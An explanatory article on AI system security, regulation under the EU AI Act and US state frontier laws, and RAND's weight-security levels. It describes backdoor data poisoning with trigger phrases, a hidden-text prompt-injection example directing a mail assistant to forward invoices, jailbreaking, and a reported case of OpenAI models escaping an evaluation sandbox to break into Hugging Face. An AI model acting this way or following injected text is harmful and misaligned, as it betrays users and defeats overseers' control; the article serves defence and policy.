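# The Cybersecurity of AI Systems and the Role of Security Firms in Regulating It

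## What does it mean to secure an AI system, and who sells that service?

The cybersecurity of AI systems means protecting AI models, and the data, software and computers they depend on, against theft, tampering and misuse. It grew out of ordinary computer security and still uses most of the same methods, such as access controls, logging and test attacks. AI adds some new problems, because a model learns its behaviour from more text than anyone can check, and because it can wrongly treat text in a document as an instruction. Since about 2023, governments in the United States, the European Union and the United Kingdom have written guidelines, standards and some binding laws on AI security. Security firms are private companies whose main business is protecting computer systems or testing how well others protect them. They comment on drafts of these rules and sell products that help companies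 follow the final versions. AI developers also pay some of these firms to test models.

Much of the policy debate concerns frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time (each law sets its own threshold). A growing share concerns AI agents, models whose tools and permissions let them act on other systems, not only produce text.

### The parts that attackers go after

An attacker can target the data a model learns from, the weights that result from training, the inputs the model reads, the tools and permissions an agent holds, or the computers the system runs on. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) maintains a much more detailed catalogue of attacks. The newest draft, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), sorts them by the type of learning, the stage in a model's life when they happen, and what the attacker wants, knows and can do. NIST has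 added a separate index for attacks on agents.

Developers take much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish. Data poisoning means tampering with that data so that the resulting model misbehaves in a way the attacker chose. To measure how much tampering this takes, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They mixed in documents where gibberish followed a trigger phrase. The attack failed with 100 such documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The poisoned models wrote normally until the trigger appeared and then produced nonsense. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier researchers had assumed that an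 attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to poison.

The team chose gibberish because it is easy to measure, but it does little harm. In another experiment, they poisoned the later stage of training in which a model learns to refuse dangerous requests, and the model then complied with such requests whenever the trigger appeared. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened one of the hidden triggers, though. The figure of 250 also may not hold for frontier models, which are far larger than 13 billion parameters.

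A simpler attack uses the model's inputs. In prompt injection, text that a model reads contains instructions that the model then follows. Suppose a company lets an AI assistant sort its incoming mail, and a stranger sends a message containing an instruction, in white letters on a white background, to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address. The mailbox's owner does not notice the instruction, but the assistant reads it and may obey, because the owner's instructions and the stranger's text reach it as one stream of words. In jailbreaking, a related attack, the user words a request so that the model drops its developer's restrictions. In *Innovation Nation*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, Whitmore (2025) said that 80% of public models could be jailbroken. She cited only unnamed research, and her employer, the security firm Palo Alto Networks,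 sells protection against such attacks.

One case from October 2026 illustrates attacks on the computers, the weights and the permissions. Fireworks AI, a Californian company with more than 10,000 customers, runs AI models for other businesses. On 6 October it found intruders in its systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that later that month criminals broke into a cloud provider that hosted some of the company's research machines, moved from there into the machines and ran their own program. That route would have worked against any company that rents computers, but the criminals' aim was more particular to AI. Fireworks counts the break-ins among a wave of attacks in which thieves hijack a company's paid access to language models and resell it, leaving the victim with the bill. Google's investigators saw fraudulent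 charges of more than $100,000 in a single day.

The intruders also reached the unfinished weights of a few customers' models, as 杨 (2026) reported in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*. Model weights are the numbers a model learned in training. They are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's involvement or monitoring. A rival who cannot get the files can instead use distillation, which means putting a very large number of questions to the model and training a second model on the answers. In September 2026 three US agencies accused six China-based companies of doing this to American models on a large scale, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

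The damage spread to Fireworks' customers because some of them had given the company keys to their own systems. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), a security engineer's account, describes what followed. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says that one of its keys gave access to a store of traces, which are records of what coding agents had read and done. Some traces still contained login credentials, and these led to a tampered extension in a copy of Cursor's marketplace. Uber says the attacker used the vendor's valid credentials to read driver's licence data, and that its own alerts did not go off. Agents need access to other systems to be useful, so attackers have reason to steal any key an agent holds or leaves in a log.

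### Three meanings of "AI cybersecurity"

"AI cybersecurity" can refer to protecting AI systems, to attacks that use AI, or to defence that uses AI. NIST's draft Cyber AI Profile, a set of guidelines for organisations that use AI, divides these into three overlapping areas called Secure, Thwart and Defend. The attacks on data, weights, inputs, permissions and computers all fall under Secure, as do most of the duties that lawmakers place on AI developers.

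The overlap was visible in July 2026, when an intruder got into Hugging Face, a company that runs a public repository of AI models and datasets, and reached internal datasets and several credentials. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), an autonomous AI agent system carried out the entire intrusion, and the company detected and analysed it largely with its own AI. Days later, OpenAI announced that the intruders were its own models, which it had been evaluating at the time, as Fatimah (2026) reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*. AI carried out the attack and much of the defence, and Hugging Face was protecting part of the AI supply chain.

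Governments took an interest mainly because of attacks carried out with AI. In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expected AI to make existing hacking techniques more efficient, but thought only attackers who were already capable would benefit in the near term. The security firm SentinelOne quoted that assessment in a submission to NIST soon afterwards. By mid-2026, an AI system had carried out an entire intrusion.

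This also makes protecting the models more important. If a model can break into computers, a thief who copies its weights gains that ability and no longer has to get past the developer's safeguards. SentinelOne's *Response to NIST AI RFI* had already argued that a successful break-in at a leading AI laboratory could affect competition between states and give criminals new capabilities.

Security firms already sell AI-based defence in quantity. Palo Alto Networks says its software reduces 90 billion events a day on the company's own network to 26,000 alerts, and those to a single incident that needs a human investigator. Industry statements often switch between meanings of AI cybersecurity. Of the ten recommendations Whitmore made to Congress, one concerned protecting AI systems, another concerned using AI for defence, and the other eight concerned cybersecurity in general.

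### The firms and how they earn their money

The largest security firms are platform vendors. CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne each sell a bundle of software that watches a customer's laptops, servers and cloud accounts and blocks what looks like an attack. Customers pay by subscription, and pay extra for specialists who come in after a breach. In May 2025 Palo Alto Networks had more than 70,000 business customers, including 97 of the Fortune 100, and also served the US federal government. SentinelOne had over 11,500 customers in early 2024. These companies treat AI as one more thing to protect. Whitmore described an approach in which a business first finds the AI systems it has, then assesses their risks and protects them. She also said her company intended to buy Protect AI, an early specialist in AI security.

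HackerOne runs bug-bounty programmes, in which organisations reward outside hackers for reporting flaws. Its customers pay for the service as well as for the rewards. The company also arranges red teaming of AI models, which means testing a system by attacking it with its owner's permission. HackerOne needs hackers who do not fear prosecution, so it takes a close interest in the law on good-faith security research. In such research, hackers look for flaws in order to have them fixed, without intending harm. HackerOne's *Public Policy* page lists support for its customers and protections for hackers among the company's lobbying aims.

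Identity companies such as Okta control who can log in to what. Their customers pay a subscription, typically per user. An AI agent needs an account and permissions, much as an employee does, and identity companies have begun to sell services for managing agents too.

Irregular belongs to a newer and smaller group of firms that specialise in testing AI models. It tests how well a model can attack computers and how well it withstands attack, and sells this service to AI developers. The policy term for such a firm is third-party assessor, an outside body that tests or audits a developer's model or its security. The tests take place in a test environment, or sandbox, a closed set of computers meant to keep the model away from real systems. This separation can fail, as it did when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

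Associations represent many of these companies by filing comments and meeting with officials, and their members fund them. The Cybersecurity Coalition represents large security and technology companies. The Hacking Policy Council, whose founding members in 2023 included HackerOne, focuses on the rules for finding and reporting flaws.

### The public bodies

On the government side, seven bodies matter most:

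- NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, writes standards and guidelines that private companies are mostly free to ignore.
- CAISI, a centre within NIST, tests AI models and makes voluntary agreements with their developers.
- CISA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, helps civilian federal agencies and the operators of critical infrastructure defend their networks.
- The NSA (National Security Agency) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the US government's military and classified systems.
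- The NCSC (National Cyber Security Centre), part of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, advises British organisations on security.
- The AI Security Institute, a British government research body, tests frontier models; its staff took part in the poisoning experiments with 250 documents.
- The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises developers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act.

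American documents from late 2026 use different terms for the same systems. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI. NIST now writes of "SI systems", and CAISI is now NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*.

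### Adviser, seller and tester

A security firm can play three roles in AI security regulation. It can advise officials on what the rules should contain, sell the controls they require, and test whether a model or a developer's defences withstand attack.

SentinelOne's nineteen-page submission to NIST combines advice with marketing. The company assessed the threat from AI-assisted attackers and presented Purple AI, a product that lets analysts search security data in plain language. After summarising the guidance it gives to clients, it made three recommendations to NIST. It then listed what a business needs from a "unified platform" and described its own platform. The company expected AI to create new risks and therefore a market for new security products, as cloud computing had in its early years.

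One firm can hold all three roles because they draw on the same knowledge. Palo Alto Networks draws its annual report on attacks from its work for victims of more than 500 major incidents, and it cites the report to lawmakers. The same experience shapes its products and is the reason to hire the company after a breach. Fireworks hired Unit 42, the firm's investigation team, to find out what had happened in October 2026, and Greig reports that Fireworks is also working with Palo Alto Networks to tighten its defences. HackerOne, which sells testing, commented on the EU's draft code of practice for general-purpose AI in January 2025 and on NIST's Cyber AI Profile a year later.

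Public bodies do not always have comparable resources. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and had no permanent director in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

The obvious worry is that a security firm will recommend what it sells, though that need not mean asking for compulsory rules. SentinelOne urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary, and warned that Europe had too few qualified assessors for the outside checks required by its Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of products that contain software. The shortage may well have been real, but SentinelOne sells software, and such a law can subject software makers to those checks. HackerOne, which sells testing, asked the US Justice Department in April 2024 for a prosecution policy that would protect independent researchers who examine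 AI systems.

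## Which laws require AI developers to secure their models?

Two laws in force in December 2026, the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, impose security duties specifically on developers of frontier models. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect on 1 January 2027. The AI Act requires developers to reach an "adequate" level of security. The three state laws require large developers to publish a description of their security practices and follow it. Britain has no equivalent AI statute. General laws on consumer protection and personal data also apply to AI companies, and in the summer of 2026 American state attorneys general began using them to investigate OpenAI.

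### General-purpose models in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for models and systems. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks. A system is a product built on a model, such as a program that ranks job applicants. The strictest rules for models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning they are capable enough to affect public health, security or society across the EU. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications), and the European Commission can designate others.

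Article 55 gives the providers of such models, in practice their developers, four duties. They must evaluate the model, which includes attacking it and documenting the results, and they must assess and reduce systemic risks. The article also requires them to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", though it sets no number of days. Finally, they must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure.

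That last clause is the only binding text on security. Recital 115, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, indicates what the legislators intended, though recitals create no duties of their own. Under the recital, protection should cover the model's entire lifecycle where appropriate, and developers should consider leaks, theft and unauthorised access. It suggests securing the weights, algorithms, servers and datasets. On this reading, a developer must protect the weights even during training.

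These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although developers have until 2 August 2027 to make older models comply. Only the Commission enforces them, through the AI Office. Since 2 August 2026, Article 101 has allowed it to fine a developer for a deliberate or negligent breach, up to 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show compliance by following a voluntary code of practice, which the European Commission and the member states have accepted as adequate. Developers that do not follow it must use other means to convince the Commission that they comply. A European harmonised standard would offer more certainty because, unlike the code, it creates a presumption of conformity, which means that a developer meeting the standard is treated as complying with the duties it covers.

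### High-risk systems, and the 2026 delay

*Article 15* concerns systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, for instance in hiring, credit scoring or law enforcement. Others are safety components of products that already need an outside safety check, such as medical devices. Providers must design these systems to have an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity and to withstand outsiders who try to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, they must also take measures against a list of attacks specific to AI:

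- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with ready-made components used in training
- adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err
- confidentiality attacks, which try to extract information that should stay private
- "model flaws", which the article does not explain.

Prompt injection is not on the list. It probably falls under inputs designed to cause a model to make mistakes, but a provider could object that a model that follows a hidden instruction is doing what it was trained to do. The general duty to withstand manipulation would still apply.

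Article 15 is not yet in force. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law took effect six days earlier, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). That law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The stated reason was that the technical standards were late and many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities. The law did not change the text of Articles 15 and 55.

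Many systems will be exempt from Article 15 for longer. If a provider has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the new date, it can keep selling the same type and model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. The exemption encourages providers to launch before the date and delay redesigns, which is bad for security because defences need regular revision.

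National market surveillance authorities will enforce Article 15 in most cases. The AI Office will enforce it when the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the system and the general-purpose model it is built on. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists this wider role among the summer's main changes. For such systems, the AI Office can inspect premises, order a company to keep records and give access to its systems, and appoint independent experts and auditors to help with monitoring. Fines for breaching Article 15 will be up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, the same as for models. The AI Office can also impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover to force a company to act.

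A high-risk AI system counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the essential requirements of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and the provider's declaration of conformity under that law covers the requirements of Article 15. The Omnibus repeats this existing rule to make it easier to find.

### California, New York and Illinois

The three state laws share one template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). They all define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and count any later fine-tuning towards the total. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Smaller developers of frontier models must report incidents and publish basic facts about each new model, but only large developers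 have security duties.

California's SB 53 came first. Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large developers must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document on how they manage the risk of a catastrophe, defined as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Among other topics, the framework must cover "Cybersecurity practices to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders (*Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*). Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or to an authority such as the police within 24 hours if it presents an imminent threat, according to a California Legislature analysis. The state's attorney general can seek a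 penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains the same clause on weights. Governor Hochul signed the original version in December 2025 and a replacement, negotiated with legislators, in March 2026. Its framework requirement is worded slightly more strictly than Illinois's, since developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each topic. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. The reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. Penalties, which the attorney general must seek in court, are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

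Illinois' *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, copies New York's deadlines and penalties. Its 72-hour deadline is much shorter than California's 15 days, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. Illinois also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states does. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit and the framework requirement, including its clause on weights, begin only on 1 January 2028. Some early summaries missed this delay. Nee's *Addressing emerging AI security requirements in new laws through AI model weights* (2026) says the law requires developers to adopt safeguards for their weights from January 2027, whereas the Act requires a framework describing their safeguards from January 2028.

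The reporting duties are narrower than their deadlines suggest. Under the New York and Illinois texts, an incident is "critical" in four cases:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

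California's definition is much the same. Although these laws are partly concerned with stolen weights, a developer would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's complete weights unless someone was hurt. This is a serious gap because any injury might come months later, after the thief had used or sold the model, and the authorities would then learn of the theft too late to help contain it.

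### A duty to be secure and a duty to publish

Under Article 55, the Commission can find a developer's security inadequate regardless of what the developer has promised. A large developer breaks the state laws if it publishes no framework, makes a materially false statement about its compliance, or fails to follow its framework, but those laws set no minimum for what the developer must commit to.

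California's legislators chose this approach knowingly. California State Assembly staff, analyzing an earlier draft of SB 53, called it "light-touch" and said that it prescribed no particular standards and only required developers to explain whether and how they managed catastrophic risks. One good reason for such a law is that security methods change faster than statutes, so a legislature that wrote today's controls into law might force companies to keep them after attackers had learned to bypass them. Publication also lets customers, journalists and rival developers compare companies' practices. Finally, an attorney general can enforce a published promise without first proving what good security would have been.

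Letting developers decide how much to promise weakens these laws. Suppose one company writes that two employees must approve every copy of its weights, and another writes that it uses "industry-leading safeguards". If both let a single employee copy the weights unchecked, the first has clearly broken its framework and the second may not have, so a cautious lawyer would advise the vaguer wording. New York's "in detail" requirement discourages this, as does a clause in all three laws that makes developers describe how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practice. But developers may black out parts of their published frameworks to protect trade secrets or their own security. That exception is necessary because a full account of a company's defences would help attackers, but it also makes vague passages harder to challenge.

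Auditors under the Illinois Act must be able to see unredacted documents, although the developer can insist that they read documents on its premises and take no notes. They must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditors' report within 30 days. But the auditors' main task is to decide whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act's requirements on frameworks and transparency, so a developer that faithfully followed a weak framework could pass.

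### How older laws reach AI security

Most American states have no law on frontier models. Their attorneys general can still act under laws against unfair or deceptive business practices, and under data protection laws, many of which require companies to take "reasonable" care of personal information. A company that falsely claims to test its products safely may have deceived the public, even if no law regulates the tests.

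Fifteen state attorneys general (2026) turned to these laws after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. On 3 August, they wrote to OpenAI that it may have broken state and federal law, "including consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes", and asked it to preserve its records of the intrusion. The Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), which led the group, said they also demanded that OpenAI not punish employees who report wrongdoing and that it stop the tests that led to the intrusion until it can show it can run them safely. Fox Business' *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records in AI agent hacking probe* (2026) noted that all fifteen were Republicans. None came from California, New York or Illinois, so none had a frontier law in their own state to rely on.

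Such a letter does not by itself require a company to do anything, but a company that destroyed records after receiving one would be in a weak position in court. Alabama went further and issued a subpoena, a legal order to hand over documents. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced the subpoena on 24 August and accused OpenAI of a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards". The subpoena is based on Alabama's Deceptive Trade Practices Act, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

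California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in early September and served a subpoena on 30 September. Dempsey's *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* (2026) notes that Bonta referred to "incidents" in the plural and said he was also monitoring whether the AI industry complied with California's laws. Those laws could include SB 53, which was already in force in July. The Hugging Face intrusion is unlikely to count as a critical safety incident under SB 53, however, because nobody is known to have died or been injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The remaining clause, on deception, would apply only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk. It may be easier to prove that OpenAI breached its own published framework.

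These cases had led to investigations and subpoenas by 21 October 2026, when Dempsey reviewed them. Dempsey also listed the Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer-protection agency, as having opened an investigation. The older laws may not fit, because they mainly protect consumers and people whose data a company holds, and the direct victim here was another company. The attorneys general would have to show that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards, or that the intrusion exposed personal data. But the older laws, unlike the new ones, have no threshold of computing power or revenue, and attorneys general can use them without waiting for a death or $1 billion of damage.

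### One developer under all the laws

An imaginary company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, which is above every threshold, and sells access to it in the EU, California, New York and Illinois. It also plans to launch a program in the EU in 2028 that uses the model to rank job applicants, which makes the program a high-risk system.

| Law | What it must do | What it must publish | What it must report | Highest fine |
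|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 55 (since August 2025) | Keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure; test the model by attacking it; reduce systemic risks | No security document | Serious incidents, without undue delay | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| AI Act, Article 15 (from December 2027 for the hiring program) | Make the program appropriately resistant to manipulation, including the listed attacks | Accuracy levels, in the instructions for use | Serious incidents, within 15 days at most, under Article 73 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
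| California, SB 53 (since January 2026) | Follow its own framework | The framework, including how it secures unreleased weights; a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; within 24 hours if the threat is imminent | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Follow its own framework; file a statement about its ownership and contacts | The framework, in detail; a report on each new model | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
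| Illinois, AI Safety Measures Act (from January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028) | Follow its own framework; hire an independent auditor every year; file a statement about its ownership and contacts | The framework; a report on each new model; a summary of the audit and a redacted copy | Critical safety incidents within 72 hours; within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |

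The company can meet many of these requirements with the same documents. A single framework written to New York's standard of detail should work in all three states, and a report ready within 72 hours also meets California's deadline. New York and Illinois may also accept compliance with a federal rule in place of their own if their officials find it strict enough. New York would accept this only for incident reports, while Illinois would accept it for the whole Act if the federal rule also required independent audits.

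Suppose that in March 2028 a departing employee copies the weights of the company's next model, and nobody is hurt. The company would have no critical safety incident to report in any of the three states. In the EU, its duty to report would depend on whether the theft counts as a "serious incident", which the AI Act defines by harm to people, critical infrastructure, fundamental rights, property or the environment. Lawyers could disagree about whether stealing weights counts as harm to property.

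The company could still face penalties after the theft. If its framework promised controls that the company did not have in place, each state's attorney general could seek up to $1 million for a first violation, or 0.05% of the company's revenue. The European Commission could investigate whether the protection had been adequate and fine the company up to $60 million, even if the company had broken no promise. For a company of this size, the potential fine under the EU clause is far larger than the penalties under the three state laws combined.

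### What the laws leave undefined

The AI Act does not define an "adequate" level of protection for a model or an "appropriate" one for a high-risk system. The level is meant to depend on the circumstances and the risks, so a program that sorts job applications need not have the defences of one that runs a power station. But the Act does not specify which attackers a developer should plan for, and keeping out a foreign intelligence service is a very different task from keeping out an ordinary criminal, with very different costs. Nolte et al., in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), examined Articles 15 and 55 alongside research on machine learning. They found shortcomings in both provisions and a gap between the legal terms and those researchers use, which they hoped standards and agreed methods of measurement would close.

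The harmonised standards for Article 15 of the EU AI Act were late, so the article now applies from December 2027 at the earliest. Article 55 took effect without a harmonised standard. Until one exists, the meaning of "adequate" cybersecurity protection in Article 55 depends largely on the code of practice and the AI Office's judgment.

The state laws require developers to describe how they protect "unreleased model weights" but don't define "unreleased". The sensible reading is that this means any weights the developer has not made public, including those of a model that customers can use only through the developer's servers. A developer could try to argue that a model is released once it goes on sale, so its framework need cover only models still in development.

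The state laws also don't name any standard that a developer must follow. WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025) predicted that companies would look first to NIST's guidelines on managing the risks of generative AI and to international standards. Those guidelines are voluntary, but a developer that says in its framework that it follows them must do so or face a penalty. Anyone who helps write such a guideline can therefore influence what the law requires of developers, without any legislature voting on the details.

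Security firms that want to become auditors under the Illinois Act must work to "generally accepted auditing standards", but the Act names none for frontier models. They must also have experience of employing or contracting people with expertise in the safety of such models, which few firms have. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have "a financial interest" in the other. The Act allows a developer to pay for the audit but does not otherwise define the term. If it covers ordinary sales contracts, a company that sells security software to a developer could not audit that developer. If it covers only shares and similar stakes, the same company could sell the controls and then certify that the developer had used them.

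## What does it take to keep a model from being stolen?

The laws that require AI developers to protect their models mostly single out the weights, which can be copied like any other file. Copying leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice a theft for months. Nobody can recall the stolen copy either, because the thief can make more and keep them on computers the developer will never find.

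A thief also avoids nearly all of a model's cost. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words), according to figures collected by RAND (2024), an American research organisation. The research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that many safeguards are in the weights or in parts closely tied to them. Anyone who has the weights can remove those safeguards and pass on an unrestricted version.

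The weights of a frontier model are easier to guard than a developer's other secrets, because they take up terabytes, which nobody can memorise, and few people need to read them. An engineer can memorise a model's design, and much training data comes from public sources.

Few losses are known. RAND counts one or possibly two irreversible leaks of a leading model, referring to models from Meta and Mistral. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights up to December 2025. Intruders later broke into Fireworks AI and reached the unfinished weights of a few customers' models. The public record probably understates the problem, since national security experts told RAND that victims never reveal the vast majority of the state attacks they know of.

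### RAND's five security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a RAND report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024), introduced the scale that developers, officials and journalists now use. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and lists 38 routes by which an attacker could reach a model's weights, sorted into nine groups. Some are ordinary hacking, such as using a known software flaw or a stolen password. Others involve bribing an employee, getting a spy hired, tampering with a supplier's product or breaking in with weapons. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Closing one route leaves the others open, so a company with excellent software security can still lose its weights if someone bribes a technician.

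The experts thought that only states could use some of the routes. The number of these routes is eight in the detailed analysis and about a dozen in the summary.

Each of the five security levels, SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the kind of attacker a system should be able to stop. A company at one level must also have all the measures from the levels below. RAND lists a little over 160 measures, with about 40 new ones at each of SL2, SL3 and SL4.

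| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical measures added |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor login, access logs, regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews, bug bounties |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Approval by several people, restricted interfaces, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
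| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their standard operations, of which they can run more than 100 a year | Encryption during use, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their handful of top-priority operations | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production, protection equal to that for Top Secret material, eight independent layers |

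SL2 does not cover threats from insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. No one could reach SL5 in 2024. RAND thought that defences against the strongest states might take about five years to develop, and that reaching SL5 would probably require help from national security agencies.

RAND based the levels on expert opinion and records of past attacks, and did not test them by building a system to any level and trying to steal from it. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed on the details of SL3, and disagreed deeply about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's top-priority operation.

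A security firm helped develop the scale. Its second author, Dan Lahav, worked at Pattern Labs and is now chief executive of Irregular, which lists *Securing AI Model Weights* among its publications. SL3 calls for test attacks by an elite, well-funded outside team, and Irregular sells testing to AI developers. The recommendation is sound, since staff who built a defence tend to overlook its gaps, but the firm could also profit from it.

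### From a rough guide to a standard

Nevo and colleagues wrote that the levels "are not meant to be used as a standard", but people soon began to use them as one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a developer that promises security measures based on RAND's report, though only once its models show certain dangerous abilities. RAND's June 2024 revision of the report was minor, but by July 2026 the programme of a NIST workshop included a RAND researcher's talk titled "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026).

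The same programme included a talk on SL5. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a task force of more than 50 participants has been working on that level, including decision-makers at AI laboratories, chip suppliers and data-centre operators. The task force's *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is a control overlay, a set of security controls selected and adapted from NIST's catalogue. The first version has 43 controls and aims for SL5 by 2028 or 2029. It starts with buildings, hardware and staff, because companies must plan those years ahead. A developer that designs a data centre without shielding or separate networks in 2026 can't easily add them in 2028.

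RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the five-level scale to the methods and know-how that make a model good. A rival can pick these up from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen, so limiting file transfers does little to protect them. The report lists 44 routes of attack, and its main remedy is compartmentalisation, or dividing up the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the top two levels, this could require isolated buildings and limits on staff travel and remote work.

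### How the main measures work

A developer first has to know where its weights are. RAND recommends keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, because a forgotten copy on a less secure machine can defeat every other precaution. The developer then reduces the number of people who can reach those systems. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights could not be secure unless that number fell to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

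Requiring two people to approve any transfer of the weights limits the harm that one person with access can do. An employee who wants to move the weights files a request, a colleague reviews it, and the system releases the file only after both have confirmed with their own security keys. A thief must then corrupt or impersonate two people. Anthropic's published practices include approval by several people for access to the systems on which it develops and runs frontier models, according to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025). The protection is weaker if reviewers approve requests out of habit, and it fails if a single administrator can switch it off.

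Encrypting a model's weights in storage, or on their way between machines, is routine. Protecting them while the model runs is harder, because the chips need them in readable form. Confidential computing is meant to protect them at this stage. The processor sets aside a sealed area of memory that even the machine's administrator cannot read. Before any weights arrive, the chip issues a signed record of the hardware and software it is running, and a separate server checks the record against an approved list. If the record matches, the server sends the decryption key into the sealed area.

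RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured confidential computing, although it was not ready for production in mid-2024. Vendors have since taken up the idea. According to *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026), in September 2026 the company OPAQUE published an open standard that ties weights to approved hardware, but its public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips. Commercial designs also tend to assume that nobody tampers with the chip itself, which is doubtful if the attacker is a state with an agent inside the data centre.

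Most people who work with a model need only its answers. A hardened interface lets them send a prompt or a training job to a small program, which returns only the result and is the only software that can read the weights. RAND wants this program to offer few operations and contain as little outside code as possible, so that reviewers can check all of it. Such an interface also eases the argument over how many staff should have access, since hundreds of researchers can use the model without being able to copy it.

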